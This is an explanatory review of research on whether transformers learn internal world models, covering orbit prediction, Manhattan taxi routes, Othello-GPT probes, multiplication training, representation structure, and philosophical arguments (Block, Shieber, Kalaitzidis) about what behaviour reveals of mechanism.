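Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (*R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

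### The inductive bias probe

A network could make such forecasts by applying Newton's law or by continuing a familiar curve. To find out which, Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Many rules fit a few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some over others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

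The simplest version of their test, the inductive bias probe, uses a walker on a line with five positions. A network first learns to predict the walker's next move (left, right or stay). The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 labelled examples. The network then labels new sequences of moves. The researchers repeat this 100 times with fresh labels, starting from the original network each time. The network should always give the same label to two sequences that end at the same position, and should often give different labels to two that end at different positions. Each property gets a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

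Every network in this experiment always produced a legal next move. But the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A limit on what transformers can compute is unlikely to explain the transformer's scores. Illegal moves never occur in the data, so the position is one plus the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, and an idealised transformer can count.

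For the orbits, the researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives those quantities directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to analyse its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance.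 The same search found Newton's law in the oracle's predictions every time, so the search method did not cause the failure.

The oracle's one advantage was that it knew the planets' masses, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and its implied law was wrong too.

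A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to supply the remaining forces. The prompt did not label these values as forces. The models have surely read Newton's law many times, so the test shows they did not recognise where it applied.

### When the data format hides the law

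In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The network therefore had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to check how well it had done so. Unlike the inductive bias probe, a linear probe examines the network's internal numbers instead of its answers. Researchers leave the network unchanged and record a list of internal numbers, *h*, for many inputs where they know the true value of some quantity *y*. They then find the weights *w* that bring the weighted sum *w* · *h* as close as possible to *y*. A good fit means that the network holds the quantity in a simple form. For the coordinates in Vafa and colleagues' network, the fit was only *R*<sup>2</sup>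 = 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network with such a poor map can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise so that the networks learned to correct small errors. The law they found inside a network depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the scores were 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because his equation determines the next position from the current and previous ones.

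The networks that saw more past positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A benchmark of forecasting accuracy would therefore have ranked the Keplerian networks above the Newtonian ones.

The reply shows that a transformer can represent the force, so Vafa and colleagues' negative result does not reflect a limit of transformers in general. Design still matters, because how far back a network's context extends is a design choice. The evidence is also indirect, since a probe can find the force in a network that never uses it to make a prediction.

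### A map of Manhattan

An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows that a probe can succeed on a network whose world model is far from coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Some networks were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks.

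The networks seemed to have learned the city's street layout. Almost 100% of the next turns they rated most likely were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. A linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

But legal next moves are weak evidence. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. A better test covers several moves at a time. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. On a measure of how well a network follows this rule, the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one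 trained on random wanderings scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the routes a network produced. Even for the network trained on random wanderings, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors could cause this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

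The faulty map caused failures when the network had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66% for the network trained on shortest routes. Replacing 10% of turns reduced it to 6%. The network trained on random walks still completed 93% of its trips when half the turns were replaced. Both networks were transformers, so not all transformers are this fragile, although the second network was larger and trained on far more data.

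Depth also seems to matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers with 48 narrow layers did substantially better on the taxi task than the 12-layer version, while widening the layers hardly helped. Following a route is a form of state tracking, so extra layers should help. The study also changed the evaluation so that failures of long-range planning would not count as errors in the map.

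### Reading and changing an Othello board

The best-known evidence that a transformer can build a usable internal model comes from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. Othello has far too many possible sequences of moves for the model to have memorised them.

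The first probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers were more complicated than a weighted sum. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that linear probes, which use only a weighted sum, work well if they are trained to label pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. A probe can therefore miss information that the network contains because the researcher looked for it in the wrong form.

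*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a quantity can be read from a network from the claim that the network uses it to produce its output. Testing the second claim requires an intervention. In Othello-GPT, researchers changed the internal numbers partway through the calculation so that a probe would read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a probe alone, although an edit can push a network into a condition that never arises in normal use.

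Training data made a large difference here too. In the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, the Othello network trained on random legal games gave consistent continuations for different openings that led to the same board, and it kept making legal moves when forced off its chosen ones. The network trained on championship games did neither, although the two had scored about equally on standard tests.

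The inductive bias probe gave a less favourable result for Othello. The 2025 study found that transformers tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, as if they had learned only enough about the board to predict legal moves. Pre-training on Othello did not improve the transformer's scores on the probe, but it raised accuracy on a new task, identifying which colour had more discs, from 75.4% to 95.6%. A low score on this probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the board.

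### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Multiplying two four-digit numbers looks like a plausible case of an architectural limit. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to give the product without writing any steps. Networks with two and twelve layers both got about 1% of products right.

The middle digits are the hard part. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call the digits of the two factors *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>*. To get digit *k* of the product, add every *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>* for which *i* + *j* = *k*, then add the carry from the previous digit:

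*ĉ<sub>k</sub>* = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>* + *r*<sub>*k*−1</sub>.

The last digit of this running sum is the answer's digit in that position, and the rest is the next carry, *r<sub>k</sub>*. For 12 × 34, the first sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry.

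With ordinary training, the network soon learned the outermost digits and later the third from the right, but never the four to its left. Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer design in two other ways. One was implicit chain of thought, in which the training examples start with every step written out and lose a few more steps each round, until only the question and answer remain. The other kept the ordinary examples but also trained two attention heads, which are parts of an attention layer, to predict the running sum *ĉ<sub>k</sub>* through a linear readout that played no part in producing the answer.

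| Training method | Layers | Products fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 2 | about 1% |
| Question and answer only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Running sum as an extra target | 2 | 99% |

Some weights therefore solve the task in the two-layer design, but ordinary training does not find them. This is the clearest case so far of a training limit that looked like an architectural one. Someone who had tested only the first two networks could have blamed the architecture, because six times as many layers made no difference.

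Looking inside the networks showed what ordinary training had missed, which the scores alone did not. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor, the middle digits of the answer responded correctly in the network trained with written steps but not in the one trained ordinarily. Linear probes also found the running sum much more accurately in the successful network. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones needed for the answer. This analysis led Bai and colleagues to try the running sum as a training target, and its success supports their explanation.

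The remedy works only for a task whose method the trainer already knows, and the experiment covers only one size of problem. Ordinary training does not always fail so badly. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier 2-billion-weight model that reached 95% after fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a single line, which puts related digits far apart. If the digit products are laid out on a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough.

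### One skull, two networks

Two networks can also give the same correct answers but differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's answer to every input on the grid.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program bred variations of them. The network produces a picture of a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers with random starting weights and trained it to reproduce the picture using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors.

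Every unit also responds to each pixel, so its behaviour can be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves did not match until the final layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

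Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same defect and that it makes them worse at generalising, learning and creating.

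Their evidence for language models is much thinner. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned one general method of adding, or separate methods for more kinds of object, and its answers do not show which. Kumar and colleagues also cite an analysis of Othello-GPT that found many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a disc has just landed on A4 and two particular squares are occupied. A network can evidently use many such rules to keep a usable representation of the board up to date.

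The main weakness of the hypothesis is that its evidence comes from small image-generating networks, which are very different from language models. Kumar and colleagues call Picbreeder a "toy domain" and their analogy imperfect. Each network learned a single image, such as a skull, so its training did little to favour learning that faces in general are symmetric, whereas a language model's training data contains countless examples of most regularities. The two networks being compared also differ in more than the training method, because Picbreeder's networks started small and grew over many generations as people chose which images to develop.

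Later studies have refined the idea, but still only in small image networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models. The network it examined was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent, but had no clean controls for features such as the mouth. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the well-organised networks kept more of what they had learned when trained on something new. This supports the claim that internal organisation has practical consequences, at least for networks of this kind.

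### Testing a benchmark by damaging the model

Researchers have begun to use a model's internals to check what a benchmark measures. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and had an AI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They estimated which weights of Llama 3.1 8B mattered most for each set of questions, and set the top 1.024% of the weights in certain layers to zero. Then they ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks and calculated

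impact = (original score − damaged score)/(original score − chance score).

If a model drops from 80% to 69% on a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, the impact is 11/55, or 0.2. A negative value means the damage improved the score.

Performance on GSM8K depended most on factual recall and on understanding how things in a passage are related, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Performance on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. Kim and colleagues' evidence is close to what Borsboom's account of validity requires, because they changed one model and observed the effect.

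The labels given to the weights are less certain than the effects of removing them. The weights that matter most for factual questions may also help the model read any question, in which case removing them would lower the GSM8K score for reasons unrelated to facts. The ten question sets are themselves small benchmarks, so they also need evidence of validity. The main results also describe a single model, and another model that solves the same problems differently could have a different profile.

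## The argument that behaviour cannot reveal structure, and the replies

The two skull networks give the same colour for every pixel although they are organised very differently. Philosophers have used imagined machines to argue more generally that correct behaviour never proves anything about the process behind it. The best-known example is in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up stored replies.

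### A machine that looks up its replies

People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team that lists every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks make sense. To keep the remarks consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

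Block's machine would pass an hour-long version of Turing's imitation game and respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. He nevertheless says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

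Block does not require the process behind intelligent behaviour to resemble ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who talked, traded and wrote papers as we do but whose minds worked differently. His machine shows only that one kind of process does not count as intelligent. Some philosophers dispute even that. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) would not allow the table to be filled by people acting out the replies, which is how Block's team fills it.

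An obvious objection is that the machine would be too big to build. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, so a conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample can refute. Someone interpreting a benchmark, however, has to work out which of the processes that could really exist produced the score.

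### How much a real machine could store

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point and calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain if it had to fit in the universe. Even with one bit in every cube 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, the universe would hold fewer than 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>. English text carries about one bit per character, so each extra character doubles the number of likely texts. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more likely conversations than the universe could store. A person can say that much in under a minute. Even if the storage were 10<sup>1000</sup> times larger, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

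The machine also has to retrieve its replies, which takes too long if they are stored light years away. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, finds that this limit cuts the longest possible conversation from 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit stored in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for 5.6 seconds.

The same reasoning applies to language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, sequences of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but 100 tokens make about 75 English words. At five bits per word, that still leaves 2<sup>375</sup>, or about 10<sup>113</sup>, plausible texts. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds only 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. If it answers well on a wide and unpredictable range of inputs, it cannot be looking up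 complete replies.

This inference depends on a fair sample. Shieber shows that a system able to handle fewer than half of all possible tests has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing 75 out of 100 random ones, and at most about a 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> chance of passing 750 out of 1,000. These figures do not apply if the questioner keeps to topics the machine was prepared for, or if a benchmark is contaminated. The range of inputs also has to be large. There are only 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a large model could store all their products, but no model could store the products of all pairs of 50-digit numbers.

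Ruling out a complete lookup table still leaves many structures that could produce the same behaviour. Block suggests a machine that stores fewer conversations and uses tricks for the rest. A network might also combine many narrow rules, as Othello-GPT seems to do. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) reports a bolder reply, that a program small enough to exist could pass only if it had concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. He finds it interesting but declines to say whether efficiency could make the difference between a mind and a lookup table.

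Aaronson, by contrast, argues that because the table is finite, a computer with enough memory could pass the test. Anyone who says that no computer ever will must therefore argue about resources, for example by claiming that every successful program needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for that claim.

### The Evaluation Trap

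In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) applies the doubt that behaviour can reveal structure to AI research as a whole. Every benchmark depends on a theory of the ability it is meant to measure, and Kalaitzidis argues that researchers who don't examine this theory cannot notice what their tests miss.

The trap has three mechanisms. First, researchers assume that success on a test carries over to the wider ability, which Kalaitzidis calls the transferability assumption. Second, they build systems to do well on the test and gradually come to understand the ability as whatever the test measures. Kalaitzidis calls this circularity and distinguishes it from ordinary tuning to a test, in which the goal stays the same but the score stops measuring it. Third, this results in behavioural approximation, in which systems produce the right outputs under test conditions but lack the mechanism the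 ability requires. When these systems fail elsewhere, engineers add data or training, although the approach itself may have reached its limit.

Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit as a remedy. The auditor states the claimed ability, identifies the theories behind the claim, and works out what those theories require of the system and its environment. Finally, the auditor checks whether the proposed test can distinguish a system with the required mechanism from one that gets the same score in another way.

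The last step can fail because of "architectural indistinguishability". Some architectures cannot support certain mechanisms, however they are trained, but a test that records only results gives the same score to a system that has the mechanism and one that imitates it. Kalaitzidis's example is a network with fixed weights and no recurrence, which supposedly cannot correct itself through real-time feedback. Counting the attempts it needs to learn a task would not reveal this.

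The example is debatable. A thermostat never changes its own settings, yet it corrects the temperature through feedback. A language model that runs a program, reads the error message and repairs the code also responds to the effects of its actions. The error message changes the model's input, though not its weights. Whether that is the right kind of feedback depends on which theory of learning one accepts.

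### An audit of tests for learning

Kalaitzidis tries out the procedure on *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026). They argue that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed. Children choose what to look at, when to experiment and when to copy someone else, but engineers make the equivalent choices for a model. A model may therefore fail in situations unlike its training data. More data cannot fully solve this, because the world keeps changing and producing rare cases.

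Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observation, for instance by predicting what comes next in a video. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M monitors signals such as prediction error and controls when the other two learn, act or replay memories. M's rules stay fixed during the system's life, like instincts, but an outer process modelled on evolution improves them over millions of simulated lives. They call this a blueprint and have not built it.

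They would test the parts separately and then together. A should learn to perceive from little data, B should adapt to a new task after few rewards, and M should switch efficiently between ways of learning as conditions change. For the whole system, they suggest comparing it with people on how many attempts it needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

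Kalaitzidis objects that these tests measure how fast performance improves but leave out how it improves. The audit compares them with the requirements of several theories:

| Theory | What learning requires | Proposed test | Test Kalaitzidis prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Correcting errors through live feedback | Attempts needed to learn a task | Disrupt the feedback and measure the change |
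| Situated cognition | Skill suited to its setting | Comparison with people's performance | Vary the task, place and social setting unpredictably |
| Sociocultural theory | Activity that uses tools, signs and relationships | Hours of exposure to language | Set tasks that depend on such aids |
| Ecological psychology | Perceiving while acting in a real environment | Amount of exposure | Require live action in an uncontrolled environment |
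| Dupoux and colleagues' own account | Choosing one's own data and way of learning | Comparison with people's performance | Compare with a system that others control |

The objection has some force. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but that count cannot show how much the model learned while playing and how much it had already learned from similar games in training.

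But parts of the audit fit the original paper poorly. Dupoux and colleagues mention ecological and sociocultural ideas only briefly and rely mostly on machine learning and developmental psychology, so it is unclear why their tests should satisfy every theory in the table. Kalaitzidis also says that System B learns from stored experience rather than live feedback, but Dupoux and colleagues define it as adjusting its actions to feedback from the environment. They compare their whole proposal to adaptive control, in which a controller keeps updating its estimates while it runs.

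The language test is also more informative than the audit implies. It limits training data, so a system could not pass if it needed as much text as current language models, which train on far more than any child hears. This limit rules out some mechanisms, much as a storage limit rules out Block's table, as long as the designers do not supply the missing knowledge in another way.

### Cutting the feedback

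Kalaitzidis does not describe the feedback test in detail, but it could work as follows. Suppose a system improves from 20% to 80% during an hour with an unfamiliar game. The experimenter gives the same game to a fresh copy and hides the results of its moves. If the copy also reaches 80%, the improvement did not depend on feedback. If it stays near 20%, the feedback was essential.

Checking whether a system stops improving without feedback is more informative than the final score, but it is still a behavioural test. A system that updates its weights after every move would stop improving, and so would one that only keeps a written record of the game. To tell them apart, the experimenter could delete the record after an hour of normal play and test again, since only the system with updated weights should keep its skill. The experimenter would need access to the system's memory and enough knowledge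 of its design to delete the right part.

Under Kalaitzidis's standard, a test fails if some system without the required mechanism can pass it. Taken literally, this is too strict for any behavioural test. Block's machine could pass every test in the table, since its stored replies could cover every possible history, including those in which someone had cut the feedback. The preferred tests are useful only if we ignore machines too large to exist, as Shieber does. But then behaviour can be evidence about structure, and the general claim that it cannot reveal structure is too strong. A narrower claim still holds, that success under one fixed set of conditions is compatible with several mechanisms that could really exist.

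The argument from architectural indistinguishability has a similar weakness. If lacking a mechanism never affects a system's behaviour, at any input length or under any disturbance, no behavioural test can detect the lack, but it doesn't limit what the system can do either. If it does affect behaviour under some conditions, researchers can test for it under those conditions, as StateBench does with long sequences of swaps.

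Kalaitzidis presents the preferred tests as candidates but has not tried them. Kalaitzidis says researchers should reject the framework if its tests predict behaviour in new situations no better than standard benchmarks do.

### A model of human choices

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) supports a related argument with data. It examines Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on over ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur's developers presented its success at predicting people's choices as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues call this an ascription fallacy, which means applying a theory of people's behaviour to a machine because its output matches theirs. Centaur was trained to predict human choices, so a close match is weak evidence about its mechanism.

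In the two-step task, a player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other rocket's usual planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may give them treasure. Suppose the rocket flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same rocket again, while one who considers the routes will switch, because the other rocket usually goes to that planet. People use a mix of both strategies.

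The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options gives ln 2, or 0.693. Centaur scored 0.51. Five general-purpose models that had no such fine-tuning, but could retrieve information about the task's rewards, scored between 0.54 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.58. A standard psychological model scored 0.61.

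This comparison is weak evidence that a close fit does not require Centaur's special training, let alone a humanlike mechanism, because the retrieved information included the reward in the current trial, which a participant does not yet know when choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 0.688, little better than guessing. They also advise caution in comparing the scores with Centaur's because the methods of estimating *p* differed.

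Da Pelo and colleagues also rated Centaur on a grid of criteria, giving it 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure. A high structure score requires a model to learn from each reward as it arrives, calculate with the routes between planets, retain information during a trial, and have a memory as limited as a person's. Centaur met only the third condition. Because it chooses in a single forward pass and has no built-in representation of the routes, they inferred that it does not calculate with them. But Othello-GPT had no built-in representation of the board either, and researchers found one in its activations, so a network's design is not enough to establish what it computes once trained.

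### Function, effort and human standards

Kalaitzidis and Da Pelo et al. both blame functionalism for the mistakes they criticise. Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or a pain is its role, which consists of its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Two systems can therefore produce the same outputs without having the same mental states. A belief's role includes combining with desires and leading to further beliefs. Nothing in Block's machine plays that role, so a functionalist can agree that the machine does not think. For functionalists, a system's organisation matters, but two very different architectures could have the same organisation at the relevant level.

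Shieber explains the disagreement over the Turing test with two comparisons. Some people think intelligence is like a cold, because a person can show the symptoms without having the germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, because someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour cannot be faking it. Many of the abilities that benchmarks measure are like fluency. A system that reliably repairs software has that ability, whatever happens inside it. Claims that the system reasons as people do, or that its method will work on problems of any length, are more like diagnosing a cold.

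The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define a model's capabilities as what it would reliably succeed at if it tried. Their definition requires no particular mechanism, but establishing a capability takes more than one score, because a low score may mean the model was not trying. Block similarly argues that someone who is paralysed, or who pretends to be stupid, still has the capacity for intelligent conversation. But a capacity depends on internal conditions, such as working muscles or, in a machine, intact fuses. So even on this account, researchers may need to know something about a system's internals to interpret its failures.

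Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's method merely because people use a different one. Da Pelo and colleagues' grid shows how this can happen, since Centaur loses points for remembering more than the three or four items that people can keep in mind. That is fair for Da Pelo and colleagues, who aim to explain human choices, but a test of what a system can do should not penalise it for having a better memory.

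### Claims that transformers have reached a limit

Dupoux and colleagues argue that the field should look beyond ever larger language models. They cite a shortage of good text, models' inability to learn anything beyond current human knowledge, too much reliance on language, and the lack of learning after deployment. They add that Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, prominent figures behind scaling, have suggested that its returns may be diminishing. Their main evidence is a comparison of how engineers train AI models with how children and animals learn. They report no experiment in which a transformer fails and another architecture succeeds. They think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

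The second concern already looks outdated, since in November 2026 AI systems proved results that no person had proved, including VP ≠ VNP. The fourth is accurate for most deployed models, but test-time training on the ARC-AGI puzzles showed that keeping the weights fixed is a choice about how to run a transformer, not a property of the architecture. Dupoux and colleagues cite similar methods but consider them minor variations on a rigid system.

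Kalaitzidis goes further and suggests that structural limits may prevent the field from achieving its most ambitious goals, but offers only conceptual arguments for this. Neither paper identifies a task that transformers provably cannot do, whereas the theorem about state tracking does so under certain conditions.
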